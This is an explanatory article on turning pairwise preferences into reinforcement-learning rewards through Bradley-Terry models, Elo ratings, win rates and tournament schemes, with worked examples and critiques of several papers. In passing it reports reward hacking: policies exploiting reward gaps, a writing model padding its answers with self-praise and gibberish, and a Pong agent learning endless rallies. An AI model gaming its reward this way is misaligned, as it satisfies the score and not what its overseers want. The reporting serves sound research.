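# Elo and Tournament Ratings as Rewards in Reinforcement Learning from Pairwise Preferences

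## From pairwise preferences to a numerical reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number (the reward) that grades what it did, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned higher rewards. In reinforcement learning from pairwise preferences, the reward is derived from comparisons rather than a hand-written formula. A person, or an AI model standing in for one, repeatedly picks the better of two outputs, and the training method converts these picks into a reward the system can maximise. Most developers do this by fitting a statistical model, called a reward model, to the picks. A smaller family of methods borrows from chess and sport, comparing outputs in matches and calculating the reward from their ratings, win rates or tournament places. The two approaches are related because today's chess rating and the usual reward model rest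 on the same equation, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

The *policy* is the rule that determines the system's next action from what it observes. The action might be a joystick move for a program that plays video games, or the next piece of text for a language model. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt by the policy, such as a played game or a written answer. For agents that use software tools, *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and tool results that ends in an answer. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, and in a maths exercise a program can check the final answer. There is no such check for a travel plan or an essay, and an improvised formula will have gaps that the policy may learn to exploit (reward hacking).

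### Why people compare more easily than they score

A comparison gives only *ordinal* information, meaning it shows which of two items is better but not by how much. A score is *cardinal*, so the distance between a 6 and an 8 should be meaningful. In theory, scores should be more useful, because they give the order as well as the distance.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested that argument on people, and it failed. They set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to give numerical answers or to see the same questions in pairs and pick the larger of each pair. They then converted the numerical answers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. Direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven tasks. For the areas of circles,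 the error rate was 6% for direct comparisons and 18% for converted scores, and for distances between cities it was 17% against 46%. The gap was smaller for advertising taglines (29% against 31%), which had no correct answer, so "error" meant disagreement between people. Comparing was also faster in every task, with a median of 84 seconds against 305 for the city distances. The researchers' explanation is that people do not compare two things by first scoring each of them.

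Each comparison carries less information than a score between 0 and 100, because it has only two possible values instead of about a hundred. Shah and colleagues' statistical analysis found that the error of the final estimates shrinks at the same rate under both methods as judgments are added, and that comparisons are more accurate only if their noise per judgment is low enough. They advise measuring the noise in both scores and comparisons on a few items with known answers before choosing a method.

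One problem with scores is that people use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a paper on judgments of aesthetic quality, one annotator's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Annotators' rankings were closer to the consensus when they compared pairs, with rank correlations of 0.777 to 0.923, than when they scored items individually, with correlations of 0.714 to 0.870.

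AI judges show a similar pattern. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports a test in which two AI judges assessed six candidate texts for each of 300 situations. Their agreement on which of two candidates was better was .877 when they compared the candidates directly and .746 when they scored each one separately. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two judges can share a bias. When the judgments were measured against the majority ranking of human participants, the gain was smaller, with .73 for direct comparison and .63 to .69 for separate scoring. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also warns that showing an AI judge two answers side by side magnifies unimportant differences in tone or style, and tends to bring out the judge's preference for longer answers or for answers in a particular position. The evidence therefore supports comparisons for consistency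 and speed, but whether they are more accurate depends on the task and the judge.

### The standard pipeline

Christiano, Leike and colleagues set the pattern for later reward modelling in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the true reward. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to watch, so people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The researchers trained a neural network to predict those judgments, and the policy learned from the predictions.

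Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of predicted rewards. In the second, software selects pairs of one- to two-second clips from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person, who chooses one, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared. The software discards pairs that can't be compared. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. The third process fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, and the policy then trains on the updated model.

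The fitting uses the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of an item winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strengths are exp(r₁) and exp(r₂), the model reads:

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. For Christiano and colleagues, r₁ is the sum of the predicted rewards over the first clip and r₂ the sum over the second. If the reward model gives the clips totals of 2 and 1, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if the person picks the second. Lowering this loss over the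 whole set of comparisons raises the totals of preferred clips above those of rejected ones.

The logistic curve reflects an assumption about the annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions that leads to it. Each output has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and the difference between an annotator's biases for two outputs follows a logistic distribution. If that difference is normally distributed instead, the result is the older Thurstone model, which has a slightly different curve.

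The plain model implies that people almost never err when one clip is far better, but real people make mistakes at a steady rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that each answer was random. They trained several reward models on different resamples of the data and averaged their outputs. For human comparison, they chose the pairs on which these models disagreed most, a method that they call crude and that made results worse on some tasks. Adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, because the equation contains only the difference r₁ − r₂. Since the zero point is therefore arbitrary, they rescaled the rewards to zero mean and constant spread before using them to train the policy.

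In some runs human contractors judged the clips, and in others a program, the "synthetic oracle", picked whichever clip had the higher true reward. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots came close to policies trained on the true reward. For two of those tasks, one of the researchers did the judging for lack of time. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier for promising behaviour. On the seven Atari games, the results from 5,500 human comparisons were more mixed, mostly similar to or a little worse than those from the same number of synthetic ones. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no true reward, using 900 of their own comparisons in under an hour.

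Two further experiments by Christiano and colleagues are relevant to competition methods. In one, they trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward, supplied by the program as a score, instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while on Atari neither was consistently ahead. The scores were exact, so human inconsistency cannot explain the gap; they suspect that widely varying reward sizes made the scores hard to fit. The other experiment showed why a reward model needs new comparisons as the policy changes. When they collected all comparisons at the start, the policy drifted into situations absent from the reward model's training data. On Pong, a table-tennis game, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

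Language-model developers use the same equation with a different network. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes how they take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer, and train it on pairs of chosen and rejected answers with the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). They usually go through the data only once to avoid overfitting. The trained model does *pointwise scoring*, which means it scores each answer independently of other answers.

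### The Elo rating as a gradient step

Christiano and colleagues liken their reward scale to Elo ratings in chess. Just as the difference in Elo points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other, the difference in predicted reward between two clips estimates the chance that a person prefers one to the other.

Arpad Elo's system gives each player a rating R. Before a match, the expected score of player 1 against player 2 is:

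E₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

After the match the rating changes to:

new R₁ = R₁ + K × (S₁ − E₁)

Player 1's score, S₁, is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw. The K-factor sets how far one result can move a rating. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) states that values of 16 or 32 reproduce Elo's original updates. Player 2's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

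For example, a judge might compare two answers to the same prompt, rated 1500 and 1600, and prefer the lower-rated one. Its expected score was 1 / (1 + 10^(100/400)) = 0.36. With K = 32, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20.5 points, and rises to 1520.5, while the other answer falls to 1579.5. If it had lost, as expected, it would have dropped only 11.5 points. The gap is now 59 points, and the lower-rated answer's expected score in a rematch is 0.42, so it is still more likely to lose.

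This update is one step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, on the Bradley-Terry loss. Write α for ln(10)/400, which is about 0.00576. Then E₁ = σ(αR₁ − αR₂), the Bradley-Terry probability with r = αR. The log loss for a single match is:

L = −S₁ ln E₁ − (1 − S₁) ln(1 − E₁)

Its derivative with respect to E₁ is (E₁ − S₁) / (E₁(1 − E₁)). The slope of the logistic curve makes the derivative of E₁ with respect to R₁ equal to αE₁(1 − E₁). Multiply the two, and the awkward factor cancels: the derivative of L with respect to R₁ is α(E₁ − S₁). Gradient descent moves R₁ against the derivative by some step size η, which gives:

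new R₁ = R₁ + ηα × (S₁ − E₁)

This is Elo's rule with K = ηα. The derivative for R₂ has the opposite sign, so the opponent loses exactly what the winner gains. The equivalence holds for the logistic version used today. Elo's first version used the normal curve, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that the rule is not an exact gradient step in that case.

The constant α also converts Elo points to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds and the unit of a Bradley-Terry reward model. One unit of log-odds equals 1/α, or about 174 Elo points. A lead of 174 points therefore means a 73% chance of winning, as does the lead of 2 over 1 in the clip example. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On the log-odds scale, K = 32 is a learning rate of about 0.18.

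Developers fit a reward model to all comparisons together, whereas Elo uses each match once, in order, with a fixed step size, so its ratings keep fluctuating. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) shows the trade-off in choosing a step size with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. The largest step size removed the bias in predicted win rates soonest but had the highest loss. Steps that shrink over time gave smoother ratings but removed the bias more slowly. The fluctuations are a nuisance in a league table, but if the rating is the reward, the policy trains on them too. A single number per player also cannot represent a cycle such as rock, paper, scissors.

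### From rewards to policy updates

Once every trajectory has a number, an algorithm has to decide which trajectories to make more likely. It works with the *advantage*, meaning how much better a trajectory did than some baseline. The widely used algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) gets its baseline from a second network, often about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, saves that expense. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments) and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

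Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every piece of text in answer i receives the advantage Aᵢ. A positive value makes the answer more likely, a negative value less likely.

Suppose one of four answers wins its match and earns a reward of 1, while the other three lose and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the winner's advantage is 1.73 and each loser's is −0.58. With the sample formula, which some software uses, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice of formula among the things that affect the estimate. If all four answers win, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

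When nearly all answers to a question earn the same reward, dividing by the standard deviation gives the few exceptions large advantages, because the divisor is small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that contains Lambert's chapter, describes a later proposal to drop the division. Without the division, hard questions, on which only a few answers succeed, count for less, even though the model may learn the most from them.

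Adding the same number to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant in the formula. It therefore doesn't matter whether ratings start at 1500 or 0, or whether they are in Elo points or log-odds. The spacing between them does matter. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce different advantages from rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 10, though the order is the same. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to get the order right, which is enough for picking the best of several answers. Under GRPO, however, the numbers assigned to an order also determine how strongly each place in it counts.

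### What a rating lacks, and three ways to use competition

A rating summarises the matches one competitor has played and gives no information about other competitors. A reward model computes a score from an output's content, so it can grade an answer that no one has compared with another.

Sun and colleagues quantify the difference. In the data they cite, Chatbot Arena rated 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. That is ample for estimating 130 ratings, and the site doesn't need to predict the strength of a model that has not yet played. In preference data for reward models, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. That is too few to estimate a separate rating for each answer, which takes at least on the order of N log N random pairings. The reward model instead predicts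 an answer's strength from observable features, as a sports analyst would for a new team. These features are the numerical representations that a language model computes from the text.

Policy training makes the problem severe because nearly every trajectory is new. A new answer starts with a rating of 1500, which gives the learner no information until someone spends the resources to run its matches. Methods that get their reward from competition have dealt with this in three ways.

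Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024), in *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards*, treat each played Atari game as a competitor and use its Elo rating directly as its reward. They store past games so that they can compare them again, and they train a network to distribute the ratings over individual moves, which restores some of a reward model's ability to generalise. They write of expert preferences, but in the Pong set-up they describe, a fixed rule compared games by score and length of play.

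Tournament results can be used as the reward. Zhang and colleagues have the trajectories in a group compete, with an AI judge deciding each match, and compute advantages from the final ranking. The results are used for only one update, so no trajectory needs a lasting rating. This method requires a new set of matches for every prompt at every step. Zhang and colleagues accept this because when an AI judge scores similar trajectories separately, the scores are so close that noise obscures the differences.

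Ratings can also be used only to choose opponents, without entering the reward. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) rates whole language models, which persist from step to step and play many matches, as Elo's chess players did. An AI judge compares the policy's answer with another model's, and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The Elo ratings, updated with K = 32, determine which model the policy is likely to face next.

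## Elo ratings of whole trajectories as the reward

In Elo-Rating based Reinforcement Learning (ERRL), Ju and colleagues rate whole trajectories as if they were chess players. They match the trajectories against each other and train the policy to produce ones with high ratings. They take the idea from ordinal utility theory, which the economists Hicks and Allen proposed in 1934. It holds that people choose by ranking their options, without measuring what each is worth. Ju and colleagues argue that a learning program may not need exact values either.

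### One round of training

ERRL stores finished games in a replay buffer. In each round, it samples N of them and pairs them at random. A judge picks the better game of each pair or declares a draw. The expected score E_A of a game A comes from Elo's formula, with a parameter η in place of the usual 400. As in chess, the result S_A should change A's rating U_A by K(S_A − E_A).

The ratings come from a neural network, the *critic*. For each situation s and action a, it estimates G(s, a), the long-term rating from that point onwards. The rating of a single step is the difference between two successive estimates, G(s_t, a_t) − γG(s_t+1, a_t+1), where the discount factor γ is 0.99. The rating of the whole game is the sum over its k steps. After a match, the critic's estimate changes by the same amount at every step:

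new G(s_t, a_t) = G(s_t, a_t) + K(S_A − E_A)/k_A

The policy then trains on the resulting step rewards with PPO.

Suppose η is 20 and K is 0.8. The default settings give these values when games average 2,000 steps, if K grows with η. Game A has 1,600 steps and a rating of 3, and game B has 2,400 steps and a rating of 5. The judge prefers A, whose expected score was 1/(1 + 10^(2/20)) = 0.443, so the Elo change is 0.8 × 0.557 = 0.446. The critic's estimate rises by 0.00028 at each of A's steps and falls by 0.00019 at each of B's. A's mistakes get the same credit as its best moves. The critic's estimates can separate the two only over many matches, because the estimate for a blunder that occurs mostly in lost games will fall more often than it rises.

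Ju and colleagues justify the even split in an appendix. Any division that adds up to the Elo change would fit the match result, but random divisions would vary too much from round to round. If the errors at different steps are independent and follow a logistic distribution, as they assume, equal shares are the most probable division.

Taken literally, though, the printed equations change the rating much less than Elo's rule does. A step's rating is one estimate minus 0.99 times the next, so if both estimates rise by the same amount, the subtraction cancels nearly all of the increase. In the example, A's rating goes up by about 0.005 instead of 0.446, so ratings would change at about 1% of the speed expected from K.

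### Why the rating needs spreading

A single number at the end of a 5,000-step game gives the policy little information about which actions mattered. Earlier methods dealt with this by fitting step rewards that add up to the game's known total. That total is fixed, so a game of Pong won by six points is always worth six points. A game's Elo rating, however, shifts as the game is matched against new opponents and as the critic learns from other matches. Ju and colleagues call this problem the absence of a fixed anchor reward. A model fitted to the ratings themselves would have to keep adjusting as they changed, so ERRL passes on only the latest change in rating.

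Because the ratings have no anchor, they also don't measure the overall quality of the games. The winner gains the points the loser loses, so a pool of bad games can have the same average rating as a pool of excellent ones. A high rating means only that a game did well against the others in the buffer.

### The Atari results

Ju and colleagues tested ERRL on four Atari games, including Pong, Space Invaders and BeamRider, with episodes of up to 5,000 steps. Sixty parallel workers on one workstation collected the episodes. The main settings were a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and η = 0.01.

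The results are learning curves with 95% confidence bands and one evaluation every 60 games. ERRL generally learned from fewer games and ended with better policies than both PPO without the Elo conversion and an earlier method for dividing a game's total reward among its steps. Ju and colleagues explain that PPO had too little to learn from because rewards were rare, and that the earlier method became unstable when the rewards came from rankings. They call the results comparable to the state of the art in their introduction, but say in their conclusion that ERRL outperforms it. The paper has no table of final scores to show which claim is right.

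No person compared the games. The "expert preferences" were fixed rules that a program applied to the score and the number of steps:

- In Pong, the game with the better score difference won. If two games had the same score and the agent had not won them, the longer game was better.
- In Space Invaders, the longer game won, and score broke ties.
- In BeamRider, the program added the score to the number of steps and preferred the game with the higher sum.

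The judge in these experiments was therefore perfectly consistent and took almost no time. A person could need eleven minutes to watch one pair, because a 5,000-step game lasts about five and a half minutes if each step covers four frames at 60 frames per second, as is usual for Atari. Christiano and colleagues' contractors watched clips of one or two seconds.

The rules also raise doubts about what caused the improvement. An untrained Pong agent loses nearly every point, so many of its games end with the same score, which gives it nothing to learn from. Breaking ties by game length adds a signal, because it rewards the agent for keeping the ball in play a little longer. If the baselines trained on the score alone, part of ERRL's lead may come from this extra information. The issue is clearest in BeamRider, where the rule orders games by a number that PPO could have used directly as its reward.

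An appendix experiment on Pong adds to the doubt. Ju and colleagues tried five sets of preferences. One compared games by score alone, another always favoured the longer of two games with equal scores, a third favoured quick wins, and a fourth ended a game once the agent was five points behind. The preference for longer games produced longer games, but Ju and colleagues write that the other variants did not reach satisfactory conclusions, and that unsuitable preferences may fail to train a useful agent. ERRL seems to depend heavily on a well-designed comparison rule, and designing one is close to the reward-design problem that ERRL was meant to avoid.

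Ju and colleagues suggest that Elo helps because it magnifies the gaps between games. This would happen with a rule as the judge, because if A beats B in every rematch, no finite gap predicts that record perfectly, and each result pushes the ratings further apart. The updates shrink as the gap grows but never reach zero, so the size of the gap depends on K and the number of rematches as well as on how good the games are. The gap is therefore not a measurement of quality, though a larger one may still help a policy learn.

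### What the η experiment tested

Ju and colleagues also trained ERRL on Pong with five values of η, from 0.001 to 0.1. They set K to 0.04η, the same ratio as 16 to 400 in chess. They multiplied η by the average number of steps per game before using it in the Elo formula. This keeps the change per step roughly constant as games get longer.

Their account of η is contradictory. They first write that a smaller η makes training faster and more volatile, but then report that a large η made training fluctuate until it collapsed, while a small one made it slow and prone to overfitting. The usable range was 0.005 to 0.05.

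The first statement is right if K stays fixed. If two games have equal ratings and K = 0.8, the winner leads by 0.8 after one match. That lead raises the winner's predicted chance of winning a rematch from 50% to 52% when η = 20, but to 72% when η = 2, so a single lucky result has a large effect when η is small.

In the experiment, however, K shrank along with η. Dividing the update rule by η shows the consequence:

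new U_A/η = U_A/η + 0.04 × (S_A − E_A)

The expected score depends only on the ratings divided by η, so one win between equally rated trajectories raises the prediction from 50% to 52% whatever the value of η. If the ratings start equal and the match results are the same, changing η only multiplies all the ratings by a constant, making them 100 times as large at η = 0.1 as at η = 0.001. With the learning rate held at 10⁻⁴, larger rewards produce larger corrections to the critic, which would explain the collapse.

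The five runs thus compared different reward scales. K/η never changed, so the runs don't show how far one result should move a rating. A pure change of scale is also consistent with Ju and colleagues' observation that games ended up between 2,100 and 2,400 steps long wherever training converged. Under GRPO, the standardisation within each group would have cancelled the scale, but ERRL's critic has to fit the rewards at their actual scale.

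### What the critic adds to a rating

Elo is a sound method for players who meet many opponents. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) shows theoretically that Elo estimates players' strengths about as fast as the best available methods when results follow the Bradley-Terry model. A stored game suits that model because its quality is fixed, but its rating does not show which moves earned it, and the game stops being useful for training once the policy no longer plays that way.

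The critic makes up for this because it takes situations and actions as input. It can rate a new game before its first match, and a match between two old games changes the rating of any game that passes through similar situations. ERRL is therefore closer to a reward model than one would expect from its name. Christiano and colleagues' model adds up the predicted rewards in a clip, so the derivative of the log loss with respect to the reward is the same at every step (E − S for the first clip). Gradient descent on those rewards would credit each step of the preferred clip equally, as ERRL does. ERRL still differs in that it compares whole games, divides the rating change by game length, and has its network estimate long-term totals instead of step rewards.

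Ju and colleagues object that earlier preference-based methods learn from one pair at a time and ignore the relations among many trajectories. But a reward model also relates trajectories to each other, because it uses one network for all of them, and this weakens their objection. The most informative baseline would have been a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same comparisons. Their discussion of the results includes two baselines, but neither is such a model, so the experiments cannot show whether Elo updates improve on ordinary reward modelling.

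Maximizing the average Elo rating is slightly different from maximizing the win rate, even when the ratings are accurate. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) illustrates this with three answers that fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. B beats A 90% of the time, C beats A 67% of the time, and B beats C 82% of the time. Their ratings in log-odds are 0 for A, 0.69 for C and 2.20 for B. An unrestricted policy would always give B, which maximizes both rating and win rate. But suppose the policy must either always give C, or give B a third of the time and A otherwise. The mixture has the higher average rating, 0.73 against 0.69, yet it beats C only 49.5% of the time, because the high rating of an occasional excellent answer can outweigh frequent losses. The difference matters whenever training limits which policies are possible.

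Ju and colleagues posted their paper in September 2024 and a second version in May 2025. They leave the theory of combining Elo with reinforcement learning, and judges with ambiguous preferences, to future work. There appears to be no independent replication or direct successor, so the evidence for ERRL comes from one group's results on four games with rule-based judges.

### Learning from rating classes

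People can also sort trajectories into ordered classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", instead of comparing them in matches. These human ratings each label a single trajectory and are unrelated to Elo ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) prefer them to comparisons because comparisons carry less information and cannot express that both options are poor.

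Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4) trains a reward model in small batches with one trajectory from each class. The model predicts a reward for every step and adds these up, discounting later steps. R4 then ranks the totals, and the loss is the mean squared difference between each trajectory's rank and its class number. For example, if three trajectories belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they provide no useful gradient for training. R4 instead uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly with the predictions.

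An earlier method from White and colleagues, rating-based RL, gives each class a numerical band and pulls the predicted totals of all its trajectories towards the middle of that band. R4 needs no bands, and trajectories in the same class can keep different predicted totals. Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimises their loss exactly when it ranks every trajectory above all those in lower classes. The proof assumes a rater who never makes mistakes and a model able to represent that rater's true reward. Many reward functions meet this condition, because it doesn't fix the distances between classes. The loss uses only the order of the classes, so renaming the three classes "good", "very good" and "excellent" would not change the training.

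In most of the experiments, a program assigned ratings or preferences from each task's true reward. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with rating-based RL and three preference-based methods on six simulated robot tasks. R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods in three tasks and reached higher final returns in four tasks. Each method had the same number of judgments, but the preference-based methods used twice as many trajectories because each comparison involves two. R4 also collected feedback on its own schedule, but the other methods did worse when they used that schedule.

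They then ran a study with eight people, who each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two robot tasks. The participants used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put only one trajectory in a class. R4 still outperformed rating-based RL on both tasks, and participants reported a low average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. No participants made pairwise comparisons, so the study cannot show that rating is easier than comparing. People also often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true rewards. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people have preferences not captured by the true reward, but it could equally be the inconsistency that Shah and colleagues measured when people scored items one at a time.

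### Learning from ties and degrees of preference

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) keeps pairwise comparisons but allows more answers than "better" and "worse". According to the paper, annotators for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference, but the training treated the two strongest as one and discarded the rest.

Liu and colleagues turn each answer into a number Z between 0 and 1. A tie is 0.5, and "slightly better" might be 0.75. The reward model's loss for a pair becomes:

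L = −Z ln σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − Z) ln σ(r₂ − r₁)

Z has the same role as the score S in Elo, where a draw counts as 0.5. With a plain "better" (Z = 1), the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows. With Z = 0.75, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10, where the model predicts a 75% chance of preference. Graded answers can therefore limit the gap, which would otherwise keep growing when a consistent judge repeatedly prefers the same trajectory.

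This works only if the numbers reflect people's preferences, so Liu and colleagues assume that the average of Z across annotators equals the share of people who would prefer the first answer. To make that more likely, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. Under this assumption, they prove that finer scales make a reward model less prone to fitting noise in its training data.

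Liu and colleagues generated all the labels from the scores of a reward model with 27 billion parameters. They converted the scores to probabilities, sampled labels with two, three or five levels, and trained two small reward models on them. On RewardBench, a test set from outside the training data, the accuracy of the Llama-based model rose from 76.7% with two levels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The accuracy of the Gemma-based model rose from 82.4% with two levels to 85.8% with three or five. On data like the training set, all the differences were under one percentage point.

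The results for ties were less consistent. With the number of training pairs held constant, the Llama-based model did best on RewardBench when 75% of the pairs were ties, and the Gemma-based model when 25% were. Some other proportions did slightly worse than no ties. Training on ties alone failed because giving every answer the same reward satisfies the loss. Liu and colleagues sampled the labels so that their averages were correct by design, so the experiments do not test whether the averages of human annotators' labels would be correct too. Liu and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the reward models but did not train a policy on them.

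## Converting the results of comparisons into rewards

Comparisons produce only wins and losses, but GRPO needs a numerical reward for every answer in the group. The same match results can lead to different policy updates, depending on how developers convert them into rewards.

Suppose a judge compares every pair among four answers to the same prompt. A beats the other three. B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, so these three form a cycle in which each has one win and two losses. The table lists the advantages that six conversions produce from such results.

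| Conversion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss against a reference (here B) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Win rate | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Rank, with ties broken in the order B, C, D | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Points from one knockout tournament | 1.51 | −0.90 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| Bradley-Terry score with a penalty | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Elo rating after six matches | 1.73 | −0.66 | −0.55 | −0.52 |

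### A win or loss against one reference answer

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a language model with 32 billion parameters to write, mainly in Chinese. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of answers and the software picks one of them at random as the reference. An AI judge then compares the answers with it:

Rᵢ = 1 if answer i gets a higher score than the reference, and −1 otherwise

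Training uses Rᵢ as the advantage, without GRPO's standardisation. Jia and colleagues argue that standardisation is unnecessary because the reference comes from the same policy, so an answer is as likely to win as to lose and the expected advantage is zero. In practice the average is slightly below zero, because ties count as losses and the reference cannot beat itself.

Because the reference is chosen at random, an answer's reward depends partly on luck. With B as the reference, A and D both earn 1, although A beat D. With C as the reference, B would earn 1 and D would earn −1. With A as the reference, all four answers would earn −1, and the policy would learn to avoid even the best one. To prevent this, the software discards a prompt if too many rewards in its group have the same sign, which for 16 answers means 13 or more. If a judge ranked all 16 consistently, this rule would discard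 the prompt whenever the reference was one of the four best or three worst answers.

The judge in these experiments was a language model that wrote out criteria and a critique before scoring each of the two answers from 0 to 10. Jia and colleagues compared their method with a baseline, GRPO with a conventional reward model. They scored the results on 211 in-house prompts with a separate reward model, whose scores correlated strongly with human judgments. Their method raised the score from 1.23 to 3.84, while the baseline scored 2.83. On WritingBench, a public test, the baseline scored higher, at 8.87 to 8.29. Jia and colleagues attributed this to reward hacking, because they had seen the baseline's answers degenerate into gibberish. The baseline's answers also averaged 1,872 in length, of which 417 was redundant explanation, such as praise of the answer itself. Answers from their method averaged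 1,292, of which 58 was redundant explanation.

The gap was smaller when both methods started from a model already trained on example answers (3.93 against 3.69 on the in-house prompts). People compared the two models on 166 test cases, preferring the new method in 28 and the baseline in 18, and rating the other 120 equal. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five.

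The pairwise judge was less accurate than the conventional reward model. On two in-house sets of writing preferences, it picked the preferred answer 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the reward model. Training with the pairwise judge still produced the better writer by most of the measures above. The comparison doesn't show why, because the two methods also differed in the kind of judge, the amount of preference data behind it and the training algorithm, not only in the conversion into rewards.

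### Win rates, ranks and tournament points

If the judge compares every pair, each answer's win rate can serve as its reward:

wᵢ = (number of matches that answer i wins) / (N − 1)

In the example, A has a win rate of 1 and B, C and D each have 1/3. GRPO standardises these win rates to 1.73 and −0.58. The conversion rightly treats B, C and D equally. Pref-GRPO, a method for training image generators, uses the win rate as its reward.

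In ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues put the answers in order and convert each one's rank, counting from 0 for the best:

rᵢ = 1 − rankᵢ / (N − 1)

When every pair has met and there are no cycles or ties, this reward equals the win rate. With four answers, both would be 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In the example, however, some rule has to put B, C and D in order. If it ranks them alphabetically, B gets an advantage of 0.45 and D gets −1.34. The policy then learns to produce more answers like B and fewer like D, even though D beat B.

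Ties are unavoidable in a knockout tournament. With eight answers, four lose their first match. ArenaRL ranks answers eliminated in the same round by the average scores the judge gave them in their matches. The four first-round losers get advantages ranging from −0.22 to −1.53, so the tie-break has a large effect. The tie-break also relies on numerical scores, which the tournament was meant to avoid, although the judge gives these scores while seeing two answers side by side. A simpler solution would be to give each tied answer the average of the rewards for the tied places. In the example, B, C and D would each get 1/3, the same as their win rate.

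Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, use points instead. An AI judge picks the winners in small groups of answers, and each winner gets a point and goes on to the next round. The software repeats the tournament several times with new draws, adds up each answer's points sᵢ, and scales the totals to the range 0 to 1:

rᵢ = (sᵢ − lowest total) / (highest total − lowest total + ε)

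As in GRPO, ε is a small constant. If a knockout pairs A with B and C with D, A earns two points, C earns one, and B and D earn none, which gives rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. C gets 0.5 only because the draw paired it with D, the one opponent it could beat. Three tournaments, one for each possible first-round draw, would give A six points and the others one each. The advantages would then match those from the win rate. Repeating a tournament therefore reduces the influence of the draw, though random draws won't balance out exactly.

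The scaling affects training only because Yang and colleagues add a separate reward of 1 for following the required format. Without that, GRPO's standardisation would cancel it. The best answer in the wrong format earns about 1 in total, the same as the worst answer in the right format. *MindFlow* (2026), a system for generating research ideas, also combines two aims by adjusting a rank-based reward for the cost of producing the idea. The fixed scale makes such a trade-off predictable, because moving up one place in a group of eight always adds 1/7 to the reward. But the increase is the same however much the neighbouring ideas differ.

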